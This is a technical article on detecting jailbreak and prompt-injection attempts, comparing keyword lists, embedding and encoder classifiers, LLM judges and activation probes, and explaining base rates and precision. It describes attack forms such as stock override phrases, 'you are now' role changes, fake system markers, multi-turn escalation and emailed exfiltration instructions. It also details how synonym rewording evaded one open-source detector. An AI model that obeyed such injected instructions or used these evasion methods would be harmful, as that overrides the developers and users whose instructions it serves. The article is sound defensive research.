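# Detecting jailbreak and prompt injection attempts: keyword lists, semantic classifiers, source tracking, session context and output checks

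## What a detector must decide, and how its errors are counted

A jailbreak and prompt injection detector is any component that screens text entering or leaving a large language model and is separate from the model itself. It screens for attempts to make the model break its rules or take orders from someone who has no right to give them. The detector scores each piece of text, and if the score is high enough, the system blocks the text, logs it or hands it to a person. The model may also refuse a bad request on its own, but that is a different mechanism with its own errors.

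Detectors are needed because language models take in all their text as one sequence, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any emails, web pages or database results the application fetches. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the resulting system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has real powers but no built-in way to separate instructions from data. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, add that a model may treat text as authoritative because of how it is phrased, wherever it came from. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how such attacks are built, list several exploits that vendors have confirmed, including one that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

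A detector does not fix any of this. It is popular mostly because it is easy to add. Liu (2026) points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that it requires no change to the model or to the agent (a model that calls tools, such as an email search, to carry out a task).

### A forbidden request or an unauthorised instruction

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its rules forbid, such as instructions for a weapon. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or the output of a tool. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The distinction matters for a detector because identifying each one requires different evidence.

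Damianakis and Psounis divide the model's input into three parts: the system prompt *s*, the user's message *u* and the outside data *d*. An injection places the attacker's text in *u* (direct) or *d* (indirect) so that the model violates the policy in *s* or the user's own intent. A jailbreak doesn't require a system prompt or outside data, because a user can coax forbidden content out of a model without overriding anyone's instructions. An injection may break only the rules of the business running the model, as when someone gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor. A single message can be both a jailbreak and an injection.

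Direct injection is the awkward case. The user is logged in and entitled to use the system, so in what sense does he lack authority? The answer is that authority comes in grades. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis put together from vendors' documents, the hard rules of the company that trained the model stand at the top. The platform's instructions come next, then the developer's, and then the user's. Tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files have no authority at all. A user may ask for a great deal, but he can't cancel what the developer laid down. (The ranking is a summary and no standard; vendors disagree, for instance, about how far a model should trust its own earlier turns.)

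Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* that there is a limit to how well classifiers that read only the text can perform, however much is invested in them. In a jailbreak or a direct injection, the sender is legitimate but the request is not, so checking the sender doesn't help a detector. In an indirect injection, the sender has no authority to give commands, but the command itself may be ordinary. One author went through all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that test agents against planted instructions, and wrote for each a situation in which a real user would want the same action. For example, sending a passport number and bank details to an outside address counts as theft in the benchmark, but a user might want this done when an agency is preparing his visa application.

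The count of 45 out of 45 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the person who invented the scenarios already believed the thesis, and a scenario only had to be "plausible" to count. The text can also still help a classifier. An email that addresses the recipient's AI assistant and demands a bank transfer is unusual whoever sent it, and a classifier can learn to detect that. But the logical point still holds that text can only make an injection more or less likely, and that only a record of where the text came from can settle whether its author had authority.

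Commercial practice divides the problem in much the same way. Microsoft sells a pair of detectors called Prompt Shields. One, formerly called "Jailbreak risk detection", looks for attacks by the user, and the other looks for instructions that a third party has hidden in documents. Direct injection and jailbreaks therefore share a detector. That seems right for practical purposes, because in both cases the attacker is the user and the text arrives through the same channel. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) classifies direct injection as injection because it overrides the system's instructions. This is the better choice for studying attacks, but for a detector it is more useful to classify text by who sent it.

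### One request on its way through the system

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest email and put the delivery date in her calendar. A detector can first check the words and meaning of her request. The model then proposes a tool call, here a search of her inbox, and a separate check can examine that call before it runs. The search returns an email written by someone outside the company. A detector can check the email's words and meaning too, but the application can also record that this text came from the search and not from the employee. If it doesn't record this when it fetches the email, the source may be impossible to recover later.

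The model reads the email and proposes its next action, normally a calendar entry. If it has obeyed an instruction planted in the email, it might instead propose sending a message to an unknown address. That action looks odd beside the original request, even if the email looked harmless. The model then writes its answer, which a detector can also check before the employee sees it.

Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers checks at these same four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), also describes detectors that work while the model is still computing, which requires access to the model's internals. Across these stages, detectors can use five signals.

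| Signal | Where a detector can read it | What it needs besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Words | User message, tool output | A list of phrases or patterns |
| Meaning | User message, tool output | A trained classifier |
| Source of the instruction | Wherever text enters the model's input | A record of who supplied the text |
| Course of the conversation | The whole run of messages and tool outputs | The earlier turns |
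| Output | Proposed tool call, final answer | Preferably the input that led to it |

Deployments tend to go wrong in the third column. An application that pastes a fetched email into the user's message loses the record of where that text came from. Microsoft advises developers to keep the parts of a prompt separate because its filters perform better when the parts are distinguished. By default those filters examine the latest user message, so a developer who wants a detector to take earlier turns into account has to arrange for it.

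### Six test items

Six short items bring out most of the differences between these signals. None of them needs a working attack text.

1. The stock override: a user types a well-worn phrase telling the model to drop its earlier instructions. A detector should flag it.
2. The reworded override: the same demand in fresh language, with none of the usual vocabulary. A detector should flag this as well.
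3. The researcher's question: someone quotes an override phrase and asks why it works. This should pass.
4. The emailed instruction: a message in the user's inbox tells the assistant to forward customer records to an outside address. A detector should flag it, though the same sentence from the user might be a proper request.
5. The password confirmation: a tool reports that it has updated a password. This should pass.
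6. The slow conversation: every message looks innocent alone, but over many turns the user leads the model towards something forbidden. A detector should flag it at some turn, and it is not obvious which.

Detectors can mistake both harmless items for attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) gave a question very like the researcher's to a simple detector that adds up weights for individual words, and it returned a 72% probability of attack. It returned 85% for a request for help in writing a system prompt that *resists* attacks. Yet in the ranking of Damianakis and Psounis, text that a user merely quotes has no authority, and only the question around it counts. Liu took the password confirmation from a banking task in AgentDojo and ran it through PIGuard, an openly available detector. The tool output consisted of the words "Password updated," and PIGuard gave it a score of 1.00, the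 top of the scale.

The attacks that Wang and colleagues survey also include slow conversations. Some open with benign questions and steer gradually towards a harmful topic, and others split one harmful question into several milder ones.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

Most detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the score above which the system treats an item as an attack. At a given threshold, the detection rate *d* is the share of real attacks that the detector flags (many papers call it the true-positive rate, or recall), and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of benign items that it flags. A detector that flagged only the stock override and the researcher's question would have caught one of four attacks, so *d* = 25%, and flagged one of two harmless items, so *f* = 50%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce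 it.

Neither rate answers the question that the person reading the alarms will ask, which is how many of them are real. That share is the precision, and it depends on a third quantity, the share *p* of all items that are attacks. Out of *N* items, *pN* are attacks and the detector flags *pdN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are benign, and it flags (1 − *p*)*fN* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms, *N* cancels:

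precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a service handles 1,000,000 messages and 100 of them are attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its precision is therefore 0.9%. The table keeps the detection rate, *d*, at 90% and varies the other values.

| Attacks per million | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
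|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Catching more attacks barely improves precision here. If the detector in the first row caught all 100, its precision would rise from 0.89% to 0.99%. Before any alarm, the odds that a message is an attack are 1 to 9,999, and an alarm multiplies them by *d*/*f*. With *f* at 1%, that factor is 90, which is strong evidence but far too little to make an attack likely. Catching every attack would raise the factor only to 100, while cutting *f* to 0.05% would raise it to 1,800.

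It is hard to say whether 100 attacks per million is realistic, because nobody seems to have good figures for live traffic. Shire and Kim call a ratio of 999 benign items to 1 attack realistic, but they assume it rather than measure it. At that ratio, the precision of their best detector falls to 7%, from 89% when one item in ten is an attack. For web pages, a rough indication comes from a scan of 1.2 billion addresses, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, which found a little over 12,000 injections, or about ten per million. An agent's real exposure could be much higher, because agents don't visit pages at random and attackers plant text where they expect agents to go. If the rate were ten per million, though, the detector in the table's second row would have a precision under 2%.

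Precision also falls in other detection tasks when the thing being detected is rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble whose false-positive rate is about nine times higher. If 1% of images are synthetic, precision is 57% for the single detector and 13% for the ensemble. Using a large language model as the judge does not avoid the problem. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on hidden manipulation in model answers, GPT-4.1's precision as a judge had already collapsed when 5% of cases were real. Because the share of attacks is so uncertain, it is sensible to report precision over a plausible range of base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for defences against impersonation.

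Published scores often don't show this problem. A common one, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign item. It measures ranking and doesn't change with how rare attacks are. Akinrele and Gowda distinguish this ranking quality from the quality of the allow-or-block decisions a deployed detector makes at one threshold. Another common score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. It depends on the share of attacks in the test set rather than in real traffic. The detector whose precision Shire and Kim put at 7% had an F1 of 0.988. Liu reports detection at the threshold where *f* is 1%, which is a clear improvement, but the table's first row shows that even this standard is lax for a service that sees few attacks.

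A detector's false-positive rate depends on its threshold and on the kind of benign text it is tested on, so a low rate on emails doesn't guarantee a low rate on tool outputs. In Liu's comparison, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails at its default threshold. It flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 67% of those from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents.

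How much harm an error does depends on what the system does next. A missed attack is not yet a breach, because the model may still refuse. A false alarm that blocks the input is final, as Shire and Kim note, since the text never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a mistaken refusal by rephrasing. A precision of 15% may be tolerable if the alarms go into a log that an analyst reads. It is hard to defend if each of the 500 false alarms stops somebody's work, especially since false alarms add up over a long conversation. Any choice of threshold therefore has to start from what an alarm triggers. Developers cannot always choose the milder response. Foundry lets them annotate suspicious text without blocking it when they protect a model, but for agents Microsoft currently lists only annotation together with blocking.

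## Keyword lists: what they catch, what rewording gets past, and where they still help

The simplest detector is a keyword list, which blocks or flags any text containing a listed word, phrase or pattern. Of the five signals, it uses only the words. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes hand-written patterns as one of three mechanisms that popular open-source detectors combine, along with trained classifiers and lookups against a store of past attacks.

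### From raw text to a block

A keyword list matches only the strings it contains, so the filter first puts the text into a standard form. It converts everything to lower case, collapses repeated spaces and removes invisible characters that someone may have inserted to break up a word. *PromptGuard a structured framework for injection resilient language models* (Alzahrani, 2026) also removes characters that imitate ordinary letters. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that decodes Base64 and URL encoding, two standard formats that hide words from a simple string search. The filter should do all of this on a copy and give the model the original text, since a program converted to lower case may no longer run.

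The next step is to match the text against the list. An entry can be a literal phrase, a regular expression, or a proximity rule. A regular expression is a pattern that covers a family of strings, such as one of several verbs followed by one of several nouns. A proximity rule fires when two words appear close together. Ahmed and colleagues sort their entries by whether the attacker wants to override the instructions, give the model a new role, or extract the system prompt.

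Each entry carries a severity, and the filter combines the severities of all the entries that match. If the threshold is 0.7, two matches with severities of 0.4 and 0.5 add up to 0.9 and trigger a block, though neither would alone. Adding severities treats the matches as separate evidence, which they often aren't, because a single phrase about the system prompt can match one entry for extraction and another for leaks. Munirathinam's tool, prompt-shield, instead takes the highest score and adds a bonus, which Munirathinam concedes still counts related signals twice.

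If the total is high enough, the filter acts. Ahmed and colleagues allow three responses: let the text through with a flag that later checks can read, replace the matching segment with a neutral placeholder, or block the whole message. A placeholder is safer than deleting the segment, which can join the words on either side into a new forbidden phrase.

### Why rewording gets past a list

A keyword list matches characters, but a language model responds to what a sentence means. Because the same request can be worded in so many ways, an attacker needs to find only one wording that the list doesn't cover and the model will follow.

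Regular expressions can catch more rewordings than a fixed list of phrases. A pattern that accepts any of ten verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns covers 480 phrases with only 24 words. But harmless requests may also match, such as when someone asks a cooking assistant to skip the earlier steps. The pattern also misses attacks that don't use this verb-and-noun form, such as a story, a hypothetical question or a message in another language.

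The following numbers are invented to show how the two effects combine. A software company's help assistant receives 20 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, and its developer keeps adding entries to its keyword list to catch the attacks that got through.

| Entries | Added at this step | Attacks caught (of 20) | Harmless messages blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Three long stock phrases | 6 | 1 |
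| 5 | "override", "forget" | 9 | 15 |
| 7 | "system prompt", "you are now" | 12 | 28 |
| 10 | "pretend", "act as", "rules" | 14 | 63 |

The first three entries catch six attacks and block one harmless message. The last three catch two more attacks but block 35 more harmless messages, such as those from customers who want to set up rules for their email. The developer added long phrases first because they were common in attacks and rare elsewhere, which left only short, ordinary words for the later entries. When attacks make up 2% of the traffic, precision falls from 86% with the first three entries to 18% with all six. At 100 attacks per million messages, about one alarm in 900 from the full list would be real.

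Six attacks still get through, and even so the example overstates how well the list works, because the attacks in it never change. Someone whose message is blocked can try again with one written like those six.

Munirathinam in effect ran this experiment. Prompt-shield has an optional detector that broadens a list systematically by comparing a message with known attack phrases word by word. It gives three points for an identical word and two for a word from the same group of synonyms, and subtracts one for a mismatch or an extra word. On a public set of attacks that consists largely of paraphrases, the detector raised the number caught from 1 to 14 out of 60. On NotInject, a set of 339 harmless messages containing words typical of attacks, it raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13. As an example of a false alarm, Munirathinam gives a request to see the instructions for a chemistry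 demonstration, which combines a verb like "reveal" with a noun like "instructions".

Munirathinam then rewrote 20 override attacks using only synonyms missing from the groups. Anyone can look up the groups because the tool is open source. The detector had caught 19 of the original attacks but caught none of the rewritten ones. The test was small, covered one style of attack, and didn't measure whether a model would still obey the new wording. The rewording probably wouldn't make much difference to a model, since language models understand synonyms well.

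### What pattern lists score in tests

The same study reports the broadest set of results for pattern matching alone. Munirathinam switched off the trained classifier and the synonym matcher and ran the remaining 26 pattern detectors on several public datasets.

| Dataset | Attacks flagged | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| deepset (mostly paraphrased attacks) | 1 of 60 | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject (mostly stock overrides) | 978 of 1,000 | none in the sample |
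| AgentDojo (tasks for agents) | 17 of 35 | 11 of 97 |
| NotInject (harmless text with attack vocabulary) | none in the set | 3 of 339 |
| AgentHarm (harmful and harmless tasks for agents) | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 |

The same keyword list caught under 2% of the attacks in one dataset and 98% in another. A list's detection rate therefore depends mostly on how many of the dataset's attacks use the wording the list was written to catch.

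In the AgentHarm row, the list flagged harmless tasks more often than harmful ones. The 44 for harmful tasks is not a fair detection rate, because a harmful task need not contain an injection. The 56 false alarms are still a concern. Munirathinam attributes them to ordinary administrative requests, which pair an action verb with a noun such as "account" or "system", much as an attack does.

Munirathinam also ran the patterns on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks, none of which had served to design the tool, and they caught 63%. The breakdown by type is more informative:

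- attacks that explicitly override instructions: about 92% on average
- attacks that try to send data out: about 99%
- subtle indirect injections, where the planted instruction reads like an ordinary request: about 37%, with individual tests ranging from 12% to 75%

The result for data theft points to an exception to the argument that rewording gets past keyword lists. An attacker can rephrase the verb, but an instruction to send data somewhere usually has to name an address or an account, which a pattern can match. Ordinary business email is also full of addresses and accounts, so the same pattern could flag harmless messages. These benchmarks included almost no harmless text, so the 99% comes without a false-positive rate, and without one it's hard to judge how useful the result is.

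Results from other tests of patterns alone vary just as widely. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, reports that 75 hand-written patterns caught 14.1% of attacks with a precision of 99.2%, on a test set with 248 attacks and 276 benign items. Catching 14.1% of 248 attacks means 35 hits, and a single false alarm would lower precision to 97.2%, so the 99.2% figure probably comes from a larger collection. It still seems believable that the list rarely flags anything and is nearly always right when it does. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a much broader baseline set of patterns caught 68.8% of attacks and flagged 12.9% of benign text.

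Alzahrani took patterns from phrases common in attacks and pruned them to limit false alarms. Used alone, the patterns had a precision of 82% and caught 70% of attacks in one test and 75% in another. False alarms included a programmer's request to override a variable in a script, and the missed attacks included some that used indirect phrasing or hypothetical framing.

Alzahrani's results for patterns combined with a trained classifier call for more caution. The combined filter blocks a message if either part flags it, so it can't raise fewer false alarms than either part alone. Yet for every 100 attacks in the first test, the reported figures imply about 15 false alarms from the patterns, 17 from the classifier and only 11 or 12 from the two together. Unless the parts had different settings in the combined run, some of these figures are wrong.

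Testing a keyword list on attacks its author already knew can be misleading. *Separating Detection Authority From Enforcement Authority in LLM Security* (hacker792559, 2026), by a pseudonymous developer, describes a filter with 174 patterns in 11 languages and a few rougher heuristics. The filter caught 96.9% of the developer's own 65 attacks, which the patterns were meant to catch. It caught only 8.7% of 1,000 jailbreaks sampled from a public collection that other researchers had gathered from Reddit, Discord and similar forums, and it flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts. At those two rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only 2.4. The collection and the software are public, but the raw results don't appear to be, so these figures rest on the developer's own report. The low score is somewhat more believable because it reflects poorly on the developer's own filter.

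(The same article credits Alzahrani with finding that patterns alone catch 23% of attacks. Alzahrani's own tables give the 70% and 75% above.)

The jailbreaks that hacker792559 quotes as misses set up fictional characters or an imaginary machine with its own rules. They contain no override phrases, fake system tags or encoded text, so a longer list of override phrases would not have caught them.

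### Patterns of structure instead of bare words

A better kind of entry describes how an attack is built. Applications usually mark which part of the model's input is the system prompt and which is the user's message. Some attacks imitate those markers, so the user's text appears to contain a new system message. A pattern can match the fake markers whatever words follow them.

Matching these markers is harder to get around than matching a list of verbs. An imitation has to resemble the real marker to work, so the attacker can't vary it freely. Ordinary users also have little reason to type such markers, though developers do when they paste in a chat log or ask about a template. An application can often deal with markers without guessing at anyone's intentions. Only the application should ever write a genuine one, so it can convert any marker in user text or fetched documents into plain characters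 before the model reads it. This removes exact imitations, so a detector is needed only for loose ones, such as a sentence falsely attributed to the developers.

Role redefinition is a weaker structural sign. Many jailbreaks tell the model that it is now somebody else, and Ahmed and colleagues include the words "you are now" among their sample signatures. But people also ask a model to act as an interviewer or an editor, and hacker792559 found such phrases in both attacks and legitimate prompts. A more sensible pattern would require a new role close to a claim that the old rules no longer apply. This would allow the interviewer prompt, but it would still block a novelist whose character is a rogue robot, and it would miss any jailbreak that only implies the old rules are gone.

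Rules about structure can also make a list worse. Alzahrani's filter rejects input with hidden code blocks, comment markers, badly nested brackets or certain escaped characters. These rules might do little harm on a bank's help page, but a programming assistant that used them would reject much of its users' work, presumably including every request to fix a missing bracket.

Akinrele and Gowda treat structure as a family of signals separate from words and meaning. In practice, structure overlaps with wording, because a pattern for detecting role redefinition still depends on someone having listed the ways to express it.

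### The six test items against a list

A list of override phrases, with entries for fake system markers and for new roles exempt from the rules, performs poorly on the six items.

| Item | Right result | Result with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Stock override | Flag | Flagged |
| Reworded override | Flag | Missed |
| Researcher's question | Pass | Flagged |
| Emailed instruction | Flag | Missed |
| Password confirmation | Pass | Passed |
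| Slow conversation | Flag | Missed |

The keyword list catches one in four attacks and flags one in two harmless items. It flags the researcher's question because the question contains the string the list is meant to catch. Exempting text inside quotation marks would let the question through, but attackers could then get past the list by putting their own text in quotation marks.

The emailed instruction contains no override phrase, only a request to forward some records. The developer could add a pattern for sending data to an outside address, but it would also match the employee's own requests. Even with that pattern, a filter that reads only the user's message would miss the email, so Ahmed and colleagues run a second, shorter list over every document their chatbot retrieves.

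A keyword list gets the password confirmation right, provided the developer has not listed "password". This is a small success, since PIGuard, a trained detector, got it wrong. Trained classifiers can learn trigger words of their own.

In the slow conversation, the list checks each message separately and finds nothing. Adding up severities across turns wouldn't help, because there are no hits to add.

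### What a list is still good for

Lists are very fast. In Corll's comparison, the patterns took less than a millisecond per message, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small neural detector, took a median of 49 milliseconds. Lists also give the same result every time, and when someone complains about a block, the developer can find the entry that caused it and remove it. A list can't follow instructions in the attacker's text, whereas a language model used as a judge might obey them. For these reasons, Corll argues that the first check on every request should be static and easy to inspect, although the check he prefers is a trained classifier that adds up learned weights for fragments of words.

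A developer can also update a list in minutes, while a classifier would need new training data. If an exact attack string starts circulating on a forum, adding it to the list will stop the people who copy and paste it, and there may well be many of them. The entry should be the whole long, odd string rather than a common word from it. If a search of past traffic finds no innocent use of the string, it is reasonable to block it outright. For anything shorter, it is better to flag the message than to block it.

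The flag can send the message to a slower and better detector. In a cascade, only flagged messages go on to the second detector, so a first-stage list that catches 14% of attacks would let the other 86% through without further checks. A message that matches nothing on the list may still be an attack. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this problem by having their trained classifier score a message even if no pattern has matched. A list can still save some work by blocking obvious attacks before the classifier runs. Alzahrani puts the saving at 45% of the classifier's load, though this presumably reflects a test set full of attacks. On a service where nearly every message is harmless, the saving would be close to nothing.

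Lists are useful for labelling logs as well. Munirathinam maps the hits from many separate detectors onto nine families of attack, so that an analyst sees "data exfiltration" and not the number of a rule, and the developer can replace rules without breaking the reports. Ahmed and colleagues raise an alert when the share of sessions with a hit rises well above its usual level. Even a bad list can support this. Suppose that a list catches 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages. If attacks rise from 0.1% to 2% of a million daily messages, the number of flags goes from about 10,090 to 11,800, which is far outside normal chance variation, although hardly any single flag means much. (A news story about jailbreaks could produce the same bump, so somebody still has to read a sample.)

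Exact matching works best when the defender chooses the string. A developer can hide a random code in the system prompt and search every answer for it, and a match is strong evidence that the model has leaked the prompt. Prompt-shield applies the same idea to tools by watching for calls to decoy tools, whose names suggest an administrator's console and which no legitimate task should require. Munirathinam claims 100% precision for this method, on the grounds that no benign request leads to such a tool. The evidence so far is twenty software tests, which confirm that the detector fires when it should but can't show how often a confused agent would call a decoy without any attack.

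## Choosing a classifier that reads for meaning

A keyword list compares characters, so it misses a reworded override attempt. A semantic classifier is a model trained to score text by its meaning, so it has a chance of treating two wordings of the same demand alike. The four common designs range from one that needs a few hundred labelled prompts and a laptop to one that needs access to the internals of the model it protects.

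### Embeddings with logistic regression

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a pretrained network computes from a text. Training rewards the network for giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A developer can leave this network unchanged, compute the embedding *x* of each labelled prompt, and fit a logistic regression, which is a formula with one weight for each number in the list:

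score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *w* · *x* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Only the weights and the constant need training, so a modest amount of data can be enough and the classifier trains very quickly.

Other classifiers can replace the logistic regression. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024), a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, performed best. On embeddings from OpenAI, its precision and detection rate were both about 87%, up to 6% better than logistic regression. However, its area under the ROC curve was only 0.76, so a randomly chosen benign prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen attack about a quarter of the time. The 87% is probably partly due to the mix of prompts in the test set.

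### Why a reworded attack can land near a known one

Suppose the stock override has the embedding *x* and a reworded version has the embedding *x*′. The total inside the formula can differ between them by at most the length of *w* times the distance between the two embeddings:

|*w* · *x*′ − *w* · *x*| ≤ ‖*w*‖ × ‖*x*′ − *x*‖

If the stock override clears the threshold by a margin *m*, the detector will therefore also flag every rewording whose embedding is closer than *m*/‖*w*‖ to the override's, a safe distance that a keyword list does not have. With invented values of 3 for the margin and 5 for the weight length, the safe distance is 0.6. If all embeddings have length 1, as is common, rewordings within that distance have a cosine similarity to the override above 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

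But nothing limits how far a rewording can move the embedding. The network learned similarity from general text and wasn't trained to group texts by what they would make a language model do. Topic often affects the embedding more than purpose does, so the researcher's question about an override may be closer to the stock override than the reworded override is. An override hidden in a story about a shipwreck may be closest to other stories. An embedding also represents the whole text, so one planted sentence in a long email may shift it only slightly. An attacker who can query the detector can keep trying wordings until one moves the embedding far enough to escape detection.

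Akinrele and Gowda included embeddings in their comparison to see whether these would withstand paraphrase. But they compared scores across datasets and didn't reword the same attacks, so their results are only indirect evidence about paraphrase.

### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa processes all the words of a text together and represents each one based on the others. Fine-tuning adds a small classification layer and also adjusts the encoder's weights. The network can then learn distinctions that measures of general similarity miss, such as the difference between a request to ignore the model's instructions and a request to ignore a typo. Most ready-made detectors, including ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, work this way.

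Training an encoder generally takes more data than training a logistic regression. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) trained several encoders on 120,021 prompts, 75,250 of them harmless. Training took roughly one to four hours on a single graphics processor, and most of the detectors took 16 to 40 milliseconds per prompt. Their best model correctly classified 96% of prompts on JavelinBench, a test set of borderline cases that they built. Datta and Rajasekar work for a company that sells such detectors.

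One of their encoders classified 98.8% of prompts correctly on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot messages with almost no jailbreaks. On JavelinBench it classified only 28% correctly, because it flagged 90% of the harmless prompts. Several of their models also scored almost perfectly on attacks from garak, a tool for testing language models, but the training data included garak prompts, so those scores are weak evidence that the models can detect new attacks.

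### A language model as judge

A developer can also give a general-purpose language model a written policy and the text in question, and ask for a verdict. This needs no training data, and changing the policy only means editing the prompt. The model can take in other facts, such as the task the user set, and can explain its verdict. However, this method is slow and expensive. Datta and Rajasekar measured about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds per prompt for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The attack can also work on the model that is checking for it.

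The verdicts depend heavily on how well the policy fits the test. On JavelinBench, GPT-4o flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts and missed 30% of attacks. On a different collection it flagged 53% of harmless prompts, and on BIPIA, a test of instructions hidden in documents, it missed 90% of attacks. Datta and Rajasekar kept the judges' prompts short to save time and didn't tune them, and both models are now old. These figures are a poor guide to what a carefully instructed judge can do today, but they suggest that a judge needs a precise definition of an attack.

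### Reading the protected model's activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A detector can take these activations as its input instead of the text. They already encode the protected model's interpretation of the prompt, so the classifier can be small. The simplest kind is a probe, which applies the logistic regression formula to activations instead of embeddings. Anthropic uses one in a cascade.

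Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, built a more elaborate version. They averaged the activations that harmful prompts produced, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They did this for many layers and token positions, and kept the direction *r* that most affects whether the model refuses. The model refuses more when *r* is added to its activations and less when *r* is removed. For a new prompt, the detector takes the activations *h* at the last token in every layer and computes *h* · *r* / ‖*r*‖, which measures how far they point towards refusal. It also runs support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, on activations from the beginning and end of the prompt. A random forest of 50 shallow trees combines all these numbers into one score.

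AlignTree works much better on forbidden requests than on overrides, which tell the model to drop its instructions. With a small Qwen model, it cut the success rate of malware requests from 91% to 4%, but that of overrides only from 50% to 41%. Override success fell from 50% to 40% with Gemma 3 12B and from 43% to 18% with Llama 3.1 8B. This is probably because the training labels separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and an override may not ask for anything harmful. AlignTree also caused no extra refusals on four sets of common-sense and science questions. That is reassuring, but it isn't a demanding test because quiz questions look nothing like attacks.

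This design should add little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. Goren and colleagues call the added time negligible in their results but "non-negligible" in their conclusion, so a developer should measure it. Each protected model needs its own classifier, whose quality depends on how well safety training has taught that model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who rents a model through an interface that returns only text can't use this design.

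### Word statistics against meaning on the same data

Akinrele and Gowda trained four detectors on the same 694 prompts, 504 attacks and 190 benign, from three public datasets. The baseline was a logistic regression on word statistics. Each word, or pair of neighbouring words, gets a value that rises with its frequency in the prompt and falls with the number of other prompts containing it, and the regression learns a weight for each word or pair. This resembles a keyword list whose entries and severities come from data instead of a developer's judgement. The other detectors were a logistic regression on embeddings and two fine-tuned encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

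They repeated the training on three random splits of the data and averaged the results. One test used 149 held-out prompts from the same three datasets, and three others used unfamiliar data:

- harmful requests from HarmBench mixed with ordinary instructions from Alpaca (768 prompts)
- injections from one public collection mixed with the benign prompts of NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks (678 prompts)
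- Qualifire, a benchmark that supplies both the attacks and the benign prompts (3,986 prompts)

The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts. It penalises a detector that does well on one class by neglecting the other. The familiar test has 109 attacks and 40 benign prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.84 for attacks and 0 for benign prompts, giving a macro-F1 of 0.42.

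Each cell below gives the macro-F1, followed by the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Familiar data | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | 0.60, 28% | 0.50, 11% | 0.81, 23% | 0.67, 4% |
| Embeddings | 0.83, 51% | 0.72, 19% | 0.61, 1% | 0.72, 6% |
| RoBERTa | 0.95, 55% | 0.75, 44% | 0.64, 11% | 0.64, 10% |
| DeBERTa | 0.93, 74% | 0.75, 34% | 0.73, 35% | 0.64, 10% |

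On familiar data, embeddings look far better than word statistics, but part of the gap comes from the threshold. Akinrele and Gowda chose each threshold on a separate set of 149 prompts. With its chosen threshold, the word-statistics detector was right on only 60% of the test prompts, while flagging everything would have been right on 73%. The two methods were much closer in ranking attacks above benign prompts, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.90 and 0.93. The detection rates of 28% and 51% are also uncertain. They were measured at a 1% false positive rate, which is less than one prompt out of the 40 benign ones, so they depend on the few benign prompts that scored highest. For word statistics, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across the three splits.

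When the benign prompts mimic attacks, the order reverses. Word statistics lead with 0.81, ahead of both encoders, and embeddings come last. However, the attacks in this test come from one dataset and the benign prompts from another, so the result doesn't show that counting words is the best way to tell attacks from harmless text with the same vocabulary. The datasets could differ in topic, length or common phrases, and any of these could identify which dataset a prompt came from without indicating its intent. The word-statistics detector wasn't trained on either dataset, so it can't have memorised them, but the word weights it learned elsewhere may happen to match the differences between them.

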